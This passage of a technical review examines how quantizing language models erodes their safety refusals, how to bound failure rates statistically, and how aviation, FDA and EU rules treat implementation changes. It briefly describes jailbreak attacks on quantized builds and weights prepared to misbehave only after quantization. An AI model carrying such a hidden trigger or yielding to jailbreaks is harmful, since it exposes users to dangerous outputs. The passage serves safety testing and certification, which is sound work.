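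| Llama 3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral-7B (near miss) | Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds were hidden dangers, compared with two of the 34 GGUF builds. Two other AWQ and GPTQ builds, both of Qwen2.5-1.5B, lost quality as well as safety, so a quality test would have caught them. No GGUF build with 4 or more bits was a hidden danger, although one Q4_K_M build failed the wider safety checks.

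Rounding may not explain the whole gap between formats. The GGUF builds ran in llama.cpp, while the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in two other programs. If the baselines also ran in llama.cpp, the AWQ and GPTQ results include any difference in how the programs present a prompt to the model. Coarser weights alone are unlikely to raise BERTScore by 8 points. An engineer could separate the causes by running the fp16 model in the same program as the quantized one. A certificate has to count the lost refusals whatever caused them, because the software is part of the deployed build.

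Kadadekar also correlated quality with safety across the formats of each model. All 36 pairings of measures had a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others. However, each correlation rests on only a few formats, and if quality and safety were unrelated, a pairing would show both signs across six models about 97 per cent of the time by chance. The result does not support using quality as a substitute for safety tests, but it does not show that the relationship really reverses between models.

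### How testers recognise a refusal

Kadadekar counted refusals by matching typical refusal phrases and by using the language model Gemma 3 12B as a judge. For one Mistral-7B build, the two methods gave refusal rates 65 percentage points apart.

The drops in the table seem to come from phrase matching. By the judge's scoring, no Q3_K_S build's refusal rate changed by more than 8.2 points, which would take Llama 3.2-1B in Q3_K_S off the list of hidden dangers. The largest changes by the judge's scoring were 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ, so both measures show very large changes.

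A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers, and its labels matched Gemma's on 89.9 per cent of them. Agreement was 91.1 per cent on harmful requests, 86.1 per cent on jailbreaks and 73.8 per cent on truthfulness. Claude's labelling was stricter for harmful answers that included disclaimers. Kadadekar reports that none of the ten builds in the table changed category.

The paper also reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.873, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. But with yes-or-no labels, 89.9 per cent agreement cannot give a kappa above about 0.80. The calculation probably pooled labels from different tasks, which understates chance agreement and so inflates kappa. Kadadekar acknowledges that the two judges may share blind spots and recommends that humans check the answers on which they disagree.

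The drops in the table have no confidence intervals, but they are all multiples of 1/220, so each refusal rate probably comes from 220 prompts. The smallest drop among the hidden dangers, 12.27 points, would be a net loss of 27 refusals. Even if 30 per cent of the answers had switched between refusal and compliance, the 95 per cent interval for that drop would be about 5 to 19 points. None of these drops is therefore likely to be due to chance.

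### Looking for warning signs inside the model

A reliable internal warning sign would let operators find dangerous builds without collecting and judging many answers. Kadadekar looked for one in 17 builds, the six models in fp16 and their 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions. One candidate was the refusal direction, a pattern in the activations associated with refusing. Its cosine similarity to the original direction stayed above 0.97 (1 means identical) in every quantized build, including those that had lost most of their refusals. The model's uncertainty about its first token and the calibration of its confidence didn't separate dangerous builds from the others either.

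The neurons that respond most differently to harmful and harmless prompts had rounding errors 1.39 times as large as those in other neurons. Safe and dangerous builds both showed this difference, so it could not identify the dangerous ones. With only 17 builds, the study could have missed a moderate relationship.

One possible explanation is that a model can still recognise a harmful request after it has stopped refusing it. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) tests recognition separately from refusal. Just before the model begins its answer, the test estimates which words each layer is ready to express and counts those related to risk, illegality and refusal. The score is the probability that a random harmful prompt produces more of these words than a random harmless prompt that sounds alarming. A high score at 4 bits would show that recognition survived quantization,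 but the model might still comply with harmful requests.

A screen based on the wording of refusals did better. It combines four features, such as how often refusals begin with the same words. It flagged all ten dangerous builds in the table for direct safety testing and cleared 23 of the other 35. However, Kadadekar set the feature weights on the same builds, and with only ten dangerous ones, the 95 per cent interval for the detection rate extends down to 72 per cent. The screen also needs the build's answers to harmful prompts, so it saves the work of judging those answers but not of generating them.

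The audit covers English prompts, single-turn conversations and small dense models, which have no routed experts. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto tested safety in Korean and Arabic as well as English, and report that quantization consistently reduced it.

Retraining can repair some of the damage that quantization does to safety. *Q-resafe* (2025) found that successful attacks rose most steeply when precision dropped from 4 bits to 3. Its method retrains the weights in the quantized model that matter most for safety. In one test, this cut the attack success rate from 42.2 per cent to 1.6 per cent. Because retraining changes the weights, the repaired model needs its own safety tests.

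### Compressed mixture-of-experts models

The evidence on mixture-of-experts models is thinner. *Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression* (ICML 2026) compares ways of compressing Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. Quantization was generally more stable than compressing the set of experts, but it still changed fairness and safety results. A method that merges similar experts caused the most instability. The effects of expert compression depended heavily on how much safety data the researchers used.

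Better benchmark scores could also be misleading. Some heavily pruned models looked less erratic on certain fairness benchmarks, even though their answers to the same prompts differed more from the original model's.

Whether route flips cause lost refusals depends partly on whether refusing relies on particular experts. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *RASA* that it does. They compared how often each expert ran on successful jailbreaks and on plain versions of the same requests, which the model refused. They retrained only the experts that ran much more often on the jailbreaks, then adjusted the routers to send jailbreaks along routes like those of the refused requests. Two models then resisted nearly all the attacks. Because the method changes both experts and routers, the result does not show how much each contributed.

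Other findings suggest a looser connection between routing and refusal. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) found that the apparent concentration of harmful prompts in a few "safety experts" largely disappeared in one model when the analysis counted all four selected experts instead of only the first. That was also the only model in which focusing on these experts made refusals significantly easier to steer. *RARE* (2026) gave models the same harmful request followed by either a refusal or a compliant answer. The selected experts differed much less between these two continuations than between different requests, so a model can refuse or comply while selecting similar experts.

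No published experiment appears to have fixed the routes of a quantized mixture-of-experts model and measured its refusals, so the link from route flips to lost refusals remains unmeasured. Felicio fixed the routes but counted token flips on mathematics problems, exam questions, code and ordinary text. *EAC-MoE* (2025) restored the original expert selections in 3-bit models and found that the models then predicted text better, but did not measure refusals either.

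To measure how changed routes affect refusals, an experimenter could let the quantized model answer harmful prompts while the reference model processes the same text alongside it. At every token, the quantized model would use the experts that the reference model selected. Comparing its refusal rate with that of an ordinary quantized run would show this effect. Routes recorded from the reference model's own answers would not be enough, because they no longer apply once the two models write different words.

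### Bounding the failure rate

Since quality scores and internal signals cannot replace refusal tests, testers have to run those tests on the deployed build. Suppose they draw 3,000 harmful prompts independently from a declared distribution and the build refuses all of them. By the same reasoning as in the earlier example with 300 prompts, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1 per cent.

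A service that receives a million such prompts could therefore still comply with about 1,000 of them. With one failure, the bound would be 0.16 per cent, and with three it would be 0.26 per cent. The testers have to fix the number of prompts in advance, because deciding when to stop based on the results invalidates the calculation. If they repair the model after a failure, they need a new sample of prompts.

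The prompts must also be independent. Three thousand variations on 100 basic requests provide much less information than 3,000 prompts drawn separately. The tests should also cover the server loads and chips in use, since these can change an answer too.

An imperfect judge weakens the bound. If the judge detects 90 per cent of failures of every kind, a test with no detected failures bounds the true failure rate at about 0.11 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. The test gives no bound for any kind of failure the judge never detects.

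A low overall failure rate can also hide a high rate in one category. If the overall rate is 0.1 per cent, a category that makes up 1 per cent of the prompts could fail 10 per cent of the time. If 150 of the 3,000 prompts belong to a category and none fails, the upper bound on that category's failure rate is still 2 per cent. Testing many builds makes a false claim more likely, because each claim has its own chance of being wrong. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that all 45 quantized builds in Kadadekar's audit have failure rates below 0.1 per cent, testers would need about 6,800 prompts per build without a failure.

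### Comparing two builds prompt by prompt

Testers who already trust the reference model may only want to show that the deployed build refuses about as often. Giving both builds the same prompts makes the comparison more precise and shows which responses changed, even if the average did not. Hua, Lotfi and Chen studied 50 quantized models in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*. They found that up to 21 per cent of responses switched between biased and unbiased while the overall score stayed the same. Uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times more likely to switch than confident ones.

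For each prompt, let D be −1 if only the reference model refuses, 1 if only the deployed build refuses, and 0 if they do the same thing. Suppose they disagree on 4 per cent of the prompts, equally often in each direction. D then has an average of 0 and a variance of 0.04, so its standard deviation is 0.2 and the standard error over n prompts is 0.2/√n. To exclude a drop of one percentage point with 95 per cent one-sided confidence, testers need

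1.645 × 0.2/√n ≤ 0.01,

which gives n ≈ 1,080.

An unpaired test would need about 4,900 prompts for each build if both refused 90 per cent of the time. The number needed for a paired test depends on how often the builds disagree, and is about 5,700 at 21 per cent disagreement.

The figure of 1,080 assumes that the observed difference is exactly zero. Even if the two builds are equally safe, the deployed build will do slightly worse in about half of all samples and fail the test. An 80 per cent chance of passing requires about 2,500 prompts.

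This calculation is one half of an equivalence test. The other half rules out a one-point rise in refusals, which would matter if the build had begun to refuse harmless requests. Kadadekar recommends such tests to anyone who needs to certify equivalence. With 220 prompts and 4 per cent disagreement, even an observed difference of zero rules out only drops larger than about 2.2 points.

Two builds can refuse equally often and still fail on different prompts. In the example with 1,080 prompts, the deployed build complies with about 22 prompts that the reference model refused and refuses about 22 others that the reference model complied with. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) defines a measure called positive damage, which counts losses without subtracting gains. In this example, the measured damage is 2 per cent, with a 95 per cent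 upper bound of about 2.9 per cent. A certificate should therefore state whether it limits the change in the refusal rate or the share of prompts that lose a refusal.

### Recalibrating a threshold

Some safeguards act only when a score crosses a threshold, and quantization can shift the scores. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer a multiple-choice question only if they are confident enough. The model abstains if its score, −ln p, exceeds a threshold τ, where p is the probability of the chosen option.

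To choose τ, they run the deployed build on calibration questions with known answers. For each of 100 candidate thresholds, they count how many questions the model would answer and how many of those answers are wrong, then calculate a 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate. They select the largest threshold whose bound is at most 10 per cent. For example, if the model answers 500 calibration questions at a given threshold, that threshold qualifies with up to 38 errors, or 7.6 per cent.

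After quantizing the models, Salem and colleagues repeated this calibration at the new precision.

| Model | Questions answered, bf16 | Questions answered, 4 bits | Errors among answers, bf16 | Errors among answers, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 75.6% | 7.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 61.8% | 6.7% | 6.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 5.8% | 5.4% | 2.5% |

The average error rate stayed below 10 per cent, but the models answered fewer questions. The table covers only recalibrated thresholds, so it does not show what would have happened if an operator had kept the old ones.

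Across the models and precisions, the observed error rate exceeded 10 per cent in 8 to 15 per cent of 500 random trials, rather than the intended 5 per cent. Salem and colleagues blame the small calibration samples, but the bound they use is valid for any sample size when the threshold is fixed in advance. The excess more probably arises because they test 100 thresholds and pick the largest that passes, and each could pass by luck. They also measured errors on a limited set of test questions, where the observed rate can exceed 10 per cent even if the true rate does not. Testers can avoid the selection problem by choosing the threshold on one sample and checking it on another.

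The guarantee assumes that future inputs are exchangeable with the calibration inputs, as they are when both are drawn independently from the same distribution. In one test, asking Qwen3-4B to write out its reasoning broke this assumption. With the old threshold, 20.3 per cent of its answers were wrong. Recalibration cut this to 6.7 per cent, but the share of questions it answered fell from 67.4 to 36.0 per cent.

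A change in the mix of inputs can have a similar effect. When the share of hard questions in the test rose from a third to half, the same model's error rate exceeded 10 per cent in 47 per cent of trials. Separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions prevented this. In a related comparison, though, a single threshold worked about as well when it was strict enough that the model answered equally few questions, so most of the benefit came from answering fewer questions.

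An operator could use the same method for a monitor that blocks harmful answers, counting each harmful answer that gets through as an error. The limit would have to be much stricter than 10 per cent. To certify that at most 0.1 per cent of the answers that get through are harmful, the operator would need a calibration sample with about 3,000 answers that got through, all labelled harmless, even if the monitor were perfect.

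### Choosing among builds after the test

A simple failure bound assumes that the operator fixes the build before drawing the test prompts. If the operator tests 1,000 candidate builds on the same prompts and deploys one with no failures, that build may have passed by luck. The certificates that Eamaz and Soltanalian propose stay valid even when the operator chooses a build this way.

Before the test, the operator gives each candidate a share of a total weight of 1, called its prior. A candidate with prior π adds a penalty K = −ln π. For a build with no failures on m prompts, the upper bound on the failure rate at confidence 1 − δ is

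1 − exp(−(K + ln(1/δ))/m).

With one candidate, π = 1 and K = 0, so the bound is the earlier 0.1 per cent for m = 3,000 and δ = 0.05. With 1,000 equally weighted candidates, K = ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 and the bound is 0.33 per cent.

Many candidates may behave identically, for example because a small change to a weight can disappear when the chip rounds the activations. Eamaz and Soltanalian add up the priors of all builds that have the same loss on every declared input. If 100 of the 1,000 candidates are equivalent, their combined prior is 0.1, so K falls to ln 10 ≈ 2.3 and the bound falls to 0.18 per cent.

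This saving requires equivalence on every declared input. An operator who has only seen the 100 builds agree on the test prompts must use fresh prompts, called probes, to check that they also agree on other inputs. If 3,000 probes show no disagreement, they add 0.1 percentage points to the bound. The rest of the bound also needs a larger allowance for chance, which brings the total to about 0.43 per cent, at a joint confidence of only 90 per cent. That is worse than the 0.33 per cent without grouping. Eamaz and Soltanalian derive the point at which grouping starts to give a lower bound even after the probes are accounted for. With 1,000 candidates and 3,000 test prompts, this happens only if a larger share of the candidates is equivalent and the operator also runs more probes. If all 1,000 candidates were equivalent, for example, the operator would need about 4,100 probes without a disagreement.

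Routing limits the method further. If changing one expert never affects the inputs or losses of the others, the operator can check each expert separately and multiply the numbers of equivalent versions. Ten equivalent versions of each of 64 experts would then give 10⁶⁴ equivalent combinations. The theorem requires fixed routes and a loss that depends on only one expert for each input. A model such as OLMoE does not meet these conditions, because it combines eight experts in each layer and its routes flip after quantization.

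Eamaz and Soltanalian certified some changes to OLMoE's output head, the final step that scores the next token. They removed weights or reversed their signs, and their experiments concern next-token predictions and losses. The output head comes after the last router, so these changes cannot alter a routing decision while the preceding text stays the same. To certify refusals, an operator would have to define the loss as a failure to refuse and test for it directly.

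### Prompts from an attacker

These bounds apply to inputs drawn the same way as the test sample, not to inputs an adversary chooses. If a build fails on 0.1 per cent of prompts, someone who tries 3,000 random prompts has a 95 per cent chance of finding a failure. An attacker who learns from each response may need far fewer attempts.

Testers can include a declared attack in the test, such as a fixed jailbreak program run with a fixed number of attempts on 3,000 randomly drawn harmful requests. If the program never succeeds, its success rate on such requests is below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The bound does not cover a different program or a larger number of attempts. The program has to attack the deployed build, because prompts that fail against the reference model may work after quantization. A model's supplier can also prepare its weights so that the model behaves well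 at full precision and misbehaves only after quantization.

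## What certification rules ask when the implementation changes

Regulators already deal with models that change between testing and use. Suppose a manufacturer has approval for a model with 16-bit weights and wants to convert it to 4-bit weights and run it on a new chip. The manufacturer needs to know which parts of the original evidence still count and what new evidence the regulator will ask for.

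European aviation guidance directly addresses changes to a model's implementation, although much of it is still in draft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. According to an EASA conference paper (EASA, 2026), the agency proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in November 2025 and Issue 03 of the concept paper in June 2026. It took comments on Issue 03 until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

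The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are jointly writing an industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US aviation regulator, gives a planned publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

The first issue will cover only supervised models that stop learning before deployment, and it excludes functions whose failure would have the most severe consequences. A second issue will cover other techniques, such as reinforcement learning, so the first probably wouldn't cover a typical chat model.

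### The trained model and the inference model

In Issue 02, EASA distinguishes the trained model, produced by the learning process, from the inference model, the executable version on the target hardware. The applicant (the company seeking approval) first records a description of the trained model. It then sets requirements for the implementation, including how far the inference model's outputs may differ from the trained model's. It must identify every conversion and optimisation, along with the tools and hardware used for each, and check how these steps affect the model's behaviour.

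EASA's list of optimisations allowed at this stage includes the choice of arithmetic, such as fixed-point format. This covers quantization, but only if the change leaves the model's behaviour and performance unaffected within the declared tolerances. Otherwise the applicant has to return to the learning process and verify the altered model there.

The list also includes Winograd convolution, whose rounding errors Jia and Rinard exploited. Being on the list therefore doesn't show that an optimisation is harmless, and approval depends on the tolerances and the evidence for them.

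After the conversion, the applicant measures the inference model's performance on the test data and explains any difference. The applicant also tests stability under disturbances such as sensor noise, and robustness in adverse conditions. Separately, the applicant must list the properties that the implementation should preserve and verify that no step has damaged them.

EASA expects this last task to require specific verification methods, such as formal proofs, but says in the same concept paper that formal methods currently appear to be limited to local evaluations. An applicant with a 4-bit language model would have to rely mostly on tests, and EASA does not say whether tests alone would be enough.

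### Deriving a tolerance from the requirements

EASA leaves the size of the tolerance to the applicant. In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), Valot, Fabre and colleagues at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA propose a way to calculate it. Their method is their own interpretation of the unpublished ED-324.

Valot and colleagues allow some drift, and reserve part of each performance requirement for it, because of the work that bit-for-bit replication would take. Engineers would have to reproduce the training software's order of operations, its approximations of functions such as the exponential, and the way the compiler assigns intermediate results to registers and memory, then repeat the work for new versions of the software.

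Suppose an error measure must not exceed a set limit. The engineers choose a margin g and show that the trained model's error is at least g below the limit. They then find a tolerance ε such that the error rises by at most g if no output drifts by more than ε. For the mean absolute error, g equals ε. One of their test models estimates a helicopter's weight with a mean absolute error of 0.053 against a limit of 0.07, so each output could drift by up to 0.017. Other measures give different tolerances, and the smallest applies. For this model it was 0.008, from R², which measures how much of the variation in the true values the model explains.

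The original model used FP32. Valot and colleagues measured the largest drift from it over 4,288 test samples.

| Number format and hardware | Largest drift | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| FP32, embedded PowerPC chip | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integers, Intel server | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integers, Intel server | 0.002 | Yes |
| fp16, Intel server | 0.003 | Yes |
| bf16, Intel server | 0.02 | No |
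| 12-bit integers, Intel server | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integers, Intel server | 0.03 | No |

Moving the model to the embedded chip without changing its number format caused about 4,000 times less drift than converting it to fp16. The experiment did not test 4-bit integers, but their steps are nearly 70 times coarser than those of 10-bit integers, so a 4-bit version would almost certainly exceed the tolerance. A build that exceeds it might still meet every requirement, because ε allows for the worst case. The applicant could measure each requirement directly on the converted model.

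The tolerance of 0.008 appears too generous. Valot and colleagues allow for a rise of ε² + 2ε|b| in the mean squared error, where b is the model's average error. For R², they divide this expression by the variance of the true values. This is correct if every output drifts by the same amount in the same direction, but drift can also raise outputs that are already too high and lower those that are too low.

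For example, suppose half the errors are 0.05 and half are −0.05, so b is zero. If each error grows by 0.01 in its own direction, the mean squared error rises from 0.0025 to 0.0036, but the formula gives a maximum rise of only 0.0001. A worst-case bound must use the mean absolute error in place of |b|. With the published figures, this reduces the tolerance to about 0.003, roughly the drift of the fp16 build.

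Valot and colleagues acknowledge that the largest drift on a test set is not a proven bound, and suggest either proving it or limiting the probability that drift exceeds it. If the 4,288 samples were independent draws from real operation, the probability of a larger drift would be below 0.07 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. In a model with routers, a route flip could make these rare exceptions much larger than any drift in the sample.

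### Tolerances for discrete choices

For a classifier, Valot and colleagues apply the tolerance to the scores from which the model picks a class, then calculate the lowest accuracy that errors of up to ε could cause. By the margin rule, a correct answer stays correct if its margin exceeds 2ε. If a model classifies 96 per cent of the test inputs correctly, but its margin is 2ε or less on correct answers that make up 4 per cent of all test inputs, its guaranteed accuracy on that test set is 92 per cent, which would satisfy a requirement of 90 per cent.

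The calculation covers the final choice of class. If the model also has routers, ε has to allow for route flips. Without a usable bound on their effect, an applicant would probably have to measure the quantized model's accuracy instead.

Valot and colleagues consider the model's meaning preserved if every performance measure that met its limit before the change still meets it afterwards. Individual answers may change, and the criterion does not cover behaviour the applicant did not list. An applicant who had listed only answer quality could have declared the "hidden danger" builds in Kadadekar's audit equivalent to the originals. If refusals matter, the applicant has to list them as a property with their own limit.

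### Moving an approved model to a new chip

EASA classes reusing an approved model on new hardware as a change of inference platform. The applicant can generally reuse the earlier evidence about data collection, labelling and training, but must again address every objective for implementation and for verifying the inference model, even if the weights are the same.

The 4-bit conversion is harder to fit into this category. If its effects stay within the declared tolerances, the applicant can treat it as part of the implementation and keep the training evidence. If they don't, the model goes back to the learning process, and the applicant can no longer assume that the training evidence is valid. The applicant cannot know which case applies until it tests the converted model.

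EASA considers its existing hardware guidance sufficient for programmable logic chips and custom circuits, but not for GPUs and other AI accelerators. It says that parallel processes on these chips interfere with each other in complex ways and that their pipelining is non-deterministic, and it expects to write specific guidance for them. An applicant moving a model to a GPU would therefore lack settled hardware guidance, even without quantization.

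EASA's wording suggests, but does not state, that it would accept each of the three kinds of claim for a different purpose. EASA mentions two ways to show that properties are preserved, which are obtaining the same results on the same test data and using formal methods. A proof that drift stays within the declared tolerance would count as a formal method. Neither way would replace the performance tests, which EASA requires on the inference model as well.

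### Changes to medical devices approved in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. However, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the maker submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the changes it describes without another submission.

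FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices divides the plan into three parts. The first describes the planned modifications. The second, the modification protocol, sets out how the maker will manage data, retrain the model if necessary, test the result and release the update. It also includes the acceptance criteria the modified device must meet. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the modifications. The maker therefore proposes the acceptance criteria, and the FDA reviews them before the maker modifies the device.

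A maker of software that detects tumours in scans might list a conversion to 4-bit weights on a named chip as a planned modification. The protocol could require the original and converted builds to process the same new set of scans, and allow the release only if a 95 per cent confidence bound excludes a loss of more than one percentage point in sensitivity, the share of tumours detected. It could also limit the number of tumours that only the original build detects. A later move to 3 bits or a different chip would need its own entry in the plan or a new review.

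Whether the FDA would authorise such a plan depends on the device and its risks. The emphasis on performance tests with acceptance criteria suggests that the evidence would normally be a statistical claim. Identical outputs or a proved bound could support the application, but the maker would still have to show that the device works on patients' data.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

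Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification to a high-risk AI system. High-risk systems include some used in recruitment or education. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change, made after the system has gone on the market or into service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter its intended purpose.

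A move to 4-bit weights on a new chip doesn't change the system's intended purpose, so an unplanned move would count as substantial only if it affected compliance. The requirements include accuracy and robustness, and the provider has to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. A quantized build that fell below the declared accuracy would clearly affect compliance. The provider has to test the new build before it can tell whether the law requires a reassessment, which is the same difficulty an aviation applicant faces.

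The provider could avoid the question by including the quantized build in the initial assessment, since the definition of substantial modification excludes changes planned there. Article 43(4) also explicitly excludes predetermined changes to systems that continue to learn. That exclusion does not cover quantizing a model with fixed weights, so the provider would have to rely on the definition.

Identical outputs would be the simplest evidence that a change has not affected accuracy. For a quantized build, a proved bound or a statistical test could serve instead if it covered the declared accuracy and the other relevant requirements. This is also an inference from the Act, which sets requirements for the system but does not prescribe how to compare two builds.

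Aviation products follow a separate route. Article 108 amends EU aviation law so that its rules take account of the same requirements, and EASA proposed its 2025 specifications in response to them. An aircraft manufacturer would therefore seek approval for the 4-bit build under aviation rules instead of through the Act's conformity assessment.
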